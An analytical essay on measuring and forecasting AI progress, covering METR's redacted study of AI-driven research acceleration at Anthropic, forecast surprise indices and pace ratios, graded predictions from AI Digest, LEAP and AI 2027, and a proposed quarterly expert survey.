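A more basic objection is that nobody knows whether each point represents the same amount of progress. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that statements such as "this model was a big leap" require a scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius, and that no measure of AI ability has one. Suppose the best models score 130, 140 and 150 in three successive years, which looks like steady progress. On another scale, where the score doubles for every ten points on the first, the same models score 1, 2 and 4, and the second gain is twice the first.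 Both scales rank the models identically, and both fit the benchmark results equally well if the curves relating ability to benchmark performance are reshaped to match.

One partial answer is to see whether different measures agree. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of trend to four measures and tested how well each trend predicted results not yet used to fit it. Progress had sped up on the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. The best explanation on those three was a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared in 2024, after which reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools. Epoch AI adds that the other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models intensively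 because a computer can check the answers.

### METR's study of Anthropic

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, which combines internal and external benchmarks, when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. The best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's version. Anthropic can also score its unreleased models.

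METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used these scores to examine whether AI is speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They estimated that the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

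Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier growth was understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz points out that released models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, and that including recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

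METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the contributions add up, AI accounts for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI's contribution Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced the finding without that limit, saying Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

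The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold close to it. Anthropic counts AI as having "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's interval includes values above and below two. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, interprets it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as showing that Anthropic has already met the threshold.

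### Evidence the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's study, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't examine much of the evidence for it.

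Publishing a conclusion without its evidence leaves readers disagreeing more than they need to. Suppose two readers each start with a 30% belief that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. Both think METR would be 90% likely to report a doubling if one had happened. The first thinks METR would be 20% likely to report one if none had, while the second, who trusts METR less, puts that at 60%. After reading a METR study that reports a doubling, the first reader's belief rises to 66% and the second's to 39%. If METR could show its evidence, they could discuss that evidence instead of how far to trust METR.

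Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too closely tied to the company, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with them. During the Anthropic study, one team member declined a job offer from the company. But METR has also published criticism of Anthropic, which suggests some independence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

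Earlier this year, Anthropic's public statements were also less informative than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely lower. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

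Anthropic says it is withholding the evidence because it could help other developers speed up. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, gave this reason in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* on 4 December, to a British House of Commons committee that had asked for the full study. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The concern is reasonable, since rivals could copy a faster training method. But withholding the evidence also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions were necessary without seeing the redacted material.

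Byrne, the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title (2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and saying that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced fears that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to demand the full study too. A confidential copy would let a few legislators question METR's judgement, but the public would then have to trust those legislators as well as METR.

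Other proposals would go further. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises a plan by METR in which some information would go to governments, some to outside researchers and some to trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledges that disclosure rules might discourage companies from looking for risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. She argues that rival companies learn about each other mainly from public information, because legal and social barriers make it hard to share details privately. Publication would also let outside scientists help set safety standards and judge which evaluators do good work.

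The AI Futures Project makes the most radical proposal, that the United States and China agree to open all AI research to each other. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice*, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher could see. This would remove the problem of private evidence, but it depends on an agreement that also stops others from using what they learn to race ahead. Without such an agreement, Anthropic's objection would apply in full.

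Outsiders don't always need full access to assess a company's claims. After Anthropic seemed to claim that Mythos made its staff four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complained that almost nothing about the survey behind the claim was public. Anthropic could have published the questions and the number of replies without helping a competitor train a better model.

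### From benchmark scores to effects in the world

Critics of benchmarks mostly accept that scores are rising but doubt what people infer from them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share METR's chart as though it showed that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work, when it measures how models do on software tasks. METR itself supplied some of the best evidence for caution. In early 2025, while benchmark scores were rising quickly, it ran a randomised trial and found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower on their own projects, although the programmers thought the tools had made them faster.

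That result is now out of date. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models seem to speed developers up, but that the trial had become unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. If developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will understate the benefit. Other ways of measuring real effects also have problems. METR (2026) noted in May that people struggle to answer complex questions about their own productivity accurately, while data on everyday use cover far more kinds of work but don't come from comparable groups.

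Measures of staff output also leave the speed of AI progress uncertain. Anthropic says its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Assuming the new code is as good as the old, he calculates that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity wouldn't give the speed of AI progress, because experiments also need computing power.

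Defenders of benchmarks can point to the stability of the trend. Fox says one of the creators of METR's chart has answered its critics and maintains that the central findings hold, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports him on the doubling time. Despite its doubts, Transformer reports that the AI Futures Project called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Measuring software tasks also makes sense if the worry is that AI will speed up AI research, because much of that research is programming, though these tasks are a worse guide to AI's abilities in medicine or teaching.

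Much of the dispute depends on whether progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to tasks that require judgement. METR's November update included both kinds. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation, and are improving at work that is harder to score. But when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

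A count of useful test designs is a poor measure of the trend, because it stays at zero while designs improve from hopeless to nearly useful. Grading each design on a scale would show the improvement, but METR would need several graders and would have to check that they agree. A dashboard that shows these grades next to scores for checkable tasks would at least keep readers from confusing the two.

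### Why a chart needs a recorded expectation

Whether an indicator shows fast progress depends on what it is compared with. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) found that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, which made progress roughly 50% faster than usual. But Greenblatt had earlier thought it plausible that models would reach a time horizon of eight hours by then, and GPT-5 had only reached a little over two.

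Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a large part of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to about tenfold growth a year. The chart alone shows that growth has stayed steady, and comparing it with the prediction shows that an expected slowdown hasn't arrived, though it could still come by the end of 2027.

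People also remember their expectations differently once they know the result. METR's study of Anthropic led several forecasters to bring their timelines forward, but Mowshowitz wrote that neither of its main conclusions surprised him. He also noted that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If both men mean the same kind of speedup, readers can compare Greenblatt's range with METR's 1.9, but they can check Mowshowitz's lack of surprise only if he also gave a number beforehand.

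## Measuring how fast AI moves relative to expectations

A gap between a forecast and an outcome can be an ordinary miss or a shock, depending on how far such forecasts usually miss. Economists therefore divide the gap by a measure of spread:

surprise = (outcome − median forecast) / spread.

The spread can be the usual size of past forecast errors, the width of one forecaster's density forecast, or the disagreement within a panel. These can be very different, so anyone who reports a surprise has to say which one they used.

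In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest task that a model would complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40. Time horizons grow exponentially, so I measure the surprise in logarithms. If her forecast is a bell curve on that scale, the 80th percentile lies 0.84 standard deviations above the median, which makes her standard deviation ln(40/24)/0.84, or about 0.6. METR's estimate for the best public models in November was up to 27 hours, so the surprise is ln(27/24)/0.6, or 0.2 standard deviations. In March Cotra called this forecast much too conservative, but it now looks nearly right. METR has moved to harder tasks since March, which may explain part of the change, and the year isn't over.

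### Surprise indices in economics

Scotti, in *Surprise and Uncertainty Indexes*, combines many surprises into one daily number for each of five economies. The forecast for each official statistic is the median of the predictions that Bloomberg collects from analysts, and the spread is the standard deviation of that statistic's past surprises. Dividing by the spread removes the units, so she can add a surprise about jobs, counted in thousands, to one about factory output, counted in percent. The index is

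S = Σ wⱼsⱼ,

where sⱼ is each surprise and wⱼ its weight.

The weights come from a statistical model of how informative each statistic is about the whole economy. In the United States, industrial production gets about 35%, employment 30% and GDP only 4%, partly because GDP figures come out late. A surprise loses weight as it ages and counts for almost nothing after about six months. Citigroup publishes a rival index whose weights depend on how strongly exchange rates react to each statistic. The two indices mostly move together.

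A positive index means the data were better than analysts expected, which can happen in a deep recession if they expected something even worse. The index can also rise without any good news. If the weight on an old surprise of −2 drops from 0.3 to 0.1, the surprise's contribution rises from −0.6 to −0.2.

Surprises in opposite directions cancel out in the surprise index, so Scotti also computes an uncertainty index, the square root of Σ wⱼsⱼ². With equal weights, surprises of +2 and −2 give a surprise index of 0 and an uncertainty index of 2. Anyone building an index for AI would need both, because forecasts have recently been much too low on some AI questions and much too high on others.

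Bloomberg's median forecasts could be improved. Scotti tested whether analysts were using the available information well, and for about two thirds of the statistics they were not. She uses the medians anyway, because markets react to forecasts that are "public and everyone can see" and not to an economist's private model. Public forecasts also help build shared awareness, because a result that beats a well-known median is the same news to everyone who knows the median, while beating an unpublished forecast surprises only the person who made it.

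Scotti had three decades of statistics from which to estimate her weights. AI has no similar record, because models reach near-maximum scores on benchmarks within a few years and few people recorded forecasts for benchmarks before 2022. Analysts of AI have mostly used a simpler measure.

### The pace ratio

The pace ratio is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed a forecast implied. When both are measured over the same period, the ratio equals the actual change divided by the forecast change. A ratio of 1 means progress went as fast as expected, and a ratio of 2 means it went twice as fast.

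AI Digest's contest told its entrants that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualised revenue of $4.7 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. In dollars, the pace ratio is

(30.4 − 4.7)/(16 − 4.7) = 25.7/11.3 ≈ 2.3.

In logarithms, which compare growth rates, it is

ln(30.4/4.7)/ln(16/4.7) = 1.87/1.22 ≈ 1.5.

If revenue grew at a steady percentage rate, a ratio of 1.5 means it passed $16 billion after about eight months instead of twelve. The logarithmic version suits revenue better because people tend to think about a young company's growth in multiples. When Epoch AI analysed the contest, it found that many of the entrants who explained their forecasts had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year.

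The starting figure was out of date, however, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion, and with this baseline the ratio is 2.5 in dollars and 1.7 in logarithms. The correction makes the forecasters look worse, because their $16 billion forecast then implies growth of 2.5 times instead of 3.4. But they might have given a higher forecast if they had seen the right figure. Threefold growth from $6.4 billion would give $19.2 billion and a logarithmic ratio of 1.4. The same question can therefore produce defensible ratios from 1.4 to 2.5, so a pace ratio means little unless its scale and baseline are stated.

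### The 2025 contest

The table lists the contest's seven numerical questions, with pace ratios calculated on the plain scale. Cybench consists of professional hacking-competition tasks, and OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
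| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The median ratio is 1.1, so the 421 entrants were about right overall, but they underestimated revenue by a factor of two and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. Their least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Some had argued that companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. The entrants overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they expected scores to climb quickly to the benchmark's ceiling.

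The near-perfect FrontierMath median was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still entering forecasts. Epoch AI reports that the median before the announcement was about 30% too low and the median after it about 10% too high. The combined median was so accurate because it mixed forecasts from people who hadn't seen the news with forecasts from people who slightly overreacted to it. Some of the outcomes are also not very reliable. The RE-Bench score comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and OSWorld's makers replaced most of its tasks during the year.

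Some entrants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across all seven questions, about 77% of these ranges did, which is close to 80%, but calibration varied by question. Entrants were too cautious about SWE-bench Verified, a familiar benchmark, where 87% of the ranges contained the answer, and overconfident about revenue, where only 58% did.

### The 2022 tournament

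In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind LEAP, scored its 2022 tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters had forecast threats to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by then. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks or competitions. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts. The figures are the probabilities that each group had given to the actual outcomes.

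| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters did so by more. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists.

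Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions favored these rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, a panel that cannot beat an extended trend line adds little to the past data, so anyone scoring an AI survey should score the trend line too.

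### Forecasts that AI overtook early

AI has already reached or nearly reached several of the LEAP panel's forecasts. Mythos nearly reached the 80% time horizon forecast for the end of 2026 before that wave of the survey had closed. In a wave that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

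That looks like four or five years of progress in a few weeks, but the test had only 15 problems. As a reader pointed out under the institute's post, each of the previous best models had solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about once in 20 attempts. The chance of a lucky result is higher than that because the question counts the best score from any model. Luck can hardly explain the later scores, however. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the record was 53%, or eight problems, by the end of 2025.

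Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. His own forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel's. The actual score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

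Anyone who claims that AI moved faster than expected needs to specify whose expectations they mean. Most LEAP panelists forecast a FrontierMath score below 32% for the end of 2026, while the median entrant in AI Digest's contest had already forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Progress on FrontierMath looks exactly as expected when compared with the contest forecasts, but far faster than expected when compared with LEAP's.

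Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard benchmark may be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Both causes would affect other forecasters too, so identifying them is more useful than reporting a score alone. Todd's account also includes areas where progress was not faster than forecast. He and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

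### The mathematics forecast

Todd also reports a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

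The researchers' median forecast was a little over 29 years away, and the Riemann proof came in less than two, which gives a pace ratio of about 15. The ratio exaggerates how wrong they were, because a breakthrough can come at any time, and someone who expects one in 29 years should not rule it out next year. If the chance were the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply a chance of about 2.3% a year, or between 4% and 5% by November 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027.

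LEAP's experts came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that is about 6% a year. Their question was easier to satisfy because substantial help was enough, which explains part of the difference between the two groups.

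### Cotra's ten predictions

Cotra made ten other predictions in January 2026, two each for game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. In each category she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She scored them on 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models.

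AI systems had clearly completed two of the easier tasks: finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. They had probably managed a third, a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether they could organise a child's birthday party, and they were close to making a four-minute film with a plot. Among the harder tasks, they were nowhere near planning a wedding. Whether they could produce a paper fit for a top mathematics journal was ambiguous, because they had found publishable results but might not have been able to write them up well enough. Cotra judged that AI was passing her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

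She counted three or four successes by mid-August, which fits her probabilities quite well. Five tasks at 80% and five at 20% should produce five successes by December, or about three by mid-August if they arrived evenly. Her impression that AI is moving faster than expected comes largely from mathematics and from tasks that were nearly done. She adds that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

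### Grading *AI 2027*

A scenario makes many dated predictions at once, so there is more to grade than in a single survey question. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) followed a fictional company from mid-2025 until its AI automates research and becomes superhuman during 2027. In February 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). It estimated that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

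OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, as predicted. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far behind expectations. The group had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, a pace ratio of about 0.2 on the plain scale.

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the group's 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. Without grouping, computing counted for more, and the mean was 75% and the median 84%. For example, if the seven computing predictions had scored 95% each and the other eight 57.5% each, the mean of all 15 would be 75%. If those eight were split into four categories,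 with computing as the fifth, the mean of the five categories would be 65%.

The group preferred the lower figures because its uncertainty was mostly about how capable a given amount of computing would make a model, and it didn't want computing power to dominate. That is a sensible reason, and the group published both sets of figures. But the choice moves the expected start of the scenario's surge in AI abilities by about a year. The surge begins 21 months after publication in the scenario, but would begin in spring 2028 at 58% of that pace and in spring 2027 at 84%.

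METR's 80% time horizon had two grades. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. Because readers had seen the faulty curve, 0.66 is the better measure of their surprise, but 1.04 is the better measure of how well the model did.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for the quantity that matters most to the scenario, how much AI speeds up research on AI software. Critics said the 65% therefore rested mainly on things like data centres and benchmarks. The forecasters replied that they had since lowered their estimate of what this speedup was when they published. Suppose they had expected it to rise from 1.2 to 1.5, and now think it rose from 1.05 to 1.25. Progress is then 0.05 out of the expected 0.3, or 17%, if measured from the original starting point,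 and 0.2 out of 0.3, or 67%, if measured from the corrected one. The reply is fair about the speed of progress, but the critics were still right that AI was helping researchers less than the scenario assumed.

### From behind schedule to ahead of it

In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again and estimated that real progress was at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Some of the increase was real, especially in revenue. Todd notes that the scenario's leading company had annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. But the group had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 score on SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been far behind schedule. Dropping a lagging prediction can raise the grade even if nothing speeds up, so the two grades don't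 show by themselves that progress accelerated.

The August grading also recorded misses. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading companies' security was weaker than in the scenario. The largest numerical error was about public attention to AI. The group suspects it chose a poor measure, because the poll it picked shows no change even though AI seems much more prominent than a year ago. AI Digest's entrants had also overestimated the answer to a similar question.

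In their November update, Lifland and colleagues combined METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before with METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the increase. They calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive of the group's August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

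The earlier grades of 70% to 90% measured how far a range of indicators had moved since April 2025, while the new grade of "five months ahead" measured how much AI was speeding up progress at one company in one month. The new grade doesn't mean that the earlier figure had risen above 100%, because total progress can be behind schedule even when the current pace is faster than predicted.

### How the forecasts moved

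The group has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Its members' expected dates grew later during 2025. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus treated this as a retreat and argued that US policy had come to rest on a forecast that never had a sound basis. The authors replied in a note added to the scenario in November 2025 that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that their medians were later. One of them had also commented under *My AI Predictions for 2027* that the scenario was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about a one in five chance of anything faster.

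Progress can therefore have a pace ratio below 1 and still be faster than a forecaster expected. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, while the scenario had it in March 2027. He expected progress at about 40% of the scenario's speed, so 65% would have been faster than he expected. Marcus also had a point, since readers tend to take a single year in a scenario's title as the forecast.

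At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029 for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028. Recent models had kept to the faster trend, so he cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, and a chart of AI progress would not show that part of the revision.

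After METR's study of Anthropic, the whole group expected AI that could replace a company's research staff to arrive in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all office work before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions from others who shortened their timelines, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also lists many people who remain sceptical.

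Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first endorsed METR's findings but then decided that people were revising their expectations too quickly. METR did not rule out that Anthropic had sharply increased the computing power for its experiments. If that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, one model implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Dividing the overall speedup of 1.7 by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.4 for AI. AI may also be indirectly responsible for the 1.24, if the company gave its researchers more computing power because AI had made them more productive. Tadepalli makes this link but counts the computing power separately.

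He also distrusts the informal polls at Anthropic in which staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speedup would mean that the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what share of their team's staff they would trade for the newest AI, the median answer was 40%, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. This understates the total speedup from AI, because the question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. Even so, the two companies' figures are too far apart for both to be a good guide to the industry. Lifland and colleagues accept that self-reports may be too high. One of their other methods, which extrapolates AI's skill at choosing research directions, also gives 2027, but it relies on METR's estimate of the recent pace.

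### Chosen questions and shared errors

How accurate AI forecasts seem depends heavily on whose forecasts one collects. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September, it had settled five of them, grading one right and four wrong, including claims that radiologists would soon be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd looked mostly at surveys and found that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. Both findings can be correct, because bold predictions get attention that a panel's median rarely receives. Even similar predictions can get different grades. The site grades the forecast that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025 as wrong, while the AI Futures Project graded its own prediction that AIs would work more like employees that year as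 fairly accurate.

The choice of tasks matters just as much, because progress may be faster than expected on one kind of task and slower on another in the same month. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, when its author had expected about four times. The same post estimates that horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than METR's. Naam finds a far larger gap there, calculating that time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

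Several surprises together are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the 2022 tournament, specialists gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities would make the results about 65 times as likely on the specialists' view. But all four depended on language models improving quickly, and if they amount to a single event, the ratio is closer to three. The same caution applies to the many forecasts that AI overtook in late 2025 and 2026, and to the people who shortened their timelines after reading the same METR study. In August, Kokotajlo gained some confidence because three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and he and his co-authors conceded that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

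Accuracy on short-run questions has so far been little guide to who is right about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. In AI Digest's contest, entrants who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later predicted benchmark results about equally well. A surprising benchmark result should therefore change beliefs about benchmarks more than beliefs about catastrophe or the economy.

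## Designing an AI exercise and testing whether it worked

LEAP has a standing panel drawn from several groups, the Philadelphia Fed publishes on a fixed calendar, and METR keeps a dated log of its measurements. A survey meant to build shared awareness of AI progress needs all three features, and should also ask people what they think others believe. The quarterly survey below combines these features.

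### The panel

The panel would have five groups: AI researchers outside the leading companies, staff of those companies, people who work on AI policy, superforecasters, and members of the public. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar set, with academic economists in place of the outside researchers. Reporting each group's results separately would let the groups see what the others believe, and would later show whose forecasts deserve trust, as Todd's scoring of recent forecasts did.

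The drawback is that each group must be large enough to give a reliable average on its own. Suppose individual answers to a probability question have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The average of 100 people then has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a gap of less than about seven points could easily be chance. At AI Impacts' rate of about $50 per questionnaire, paying four specialist groups of 100 would cost $80,000 a year. A public group of 1,000 and staff salaries would add to that.

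The same people would answer every quarter. Some will leave, so the organisers would recruit replacements once a year and report each change in the answers twice, once for the whole panel and once for people who answered both rounds.

### The questions

Six core questions would stay the same in every round: METR's 80% time horizon, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the revenue of named AI companies, the speed of AI research compared with a fixed earlier period, employment in one occupation that AI could affect, and losses from cybercrime. For each, panelists would give their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the end of the next calendar year and the end of 2030. That is 36 numbers, which is probably close to the most that people will estimate carefully four times a year.

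The release would lead with the nearer date. *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations* (Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues) reports an experiment with more than 25,000 Americans in which information about interest rates in the current and following year strongly affected people's expectations.

Four more questions, proposed by officials and other users, would change each time so that the survey can cover new subjects. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a critique of AI forecasting tests, warns that questions that don't come from decision-makers risk turning forecasting into "a parlor game". The drawbacks of rotating questions are that their answers can't be tracked over time and that users may lobby for questions whose answers will suit them.

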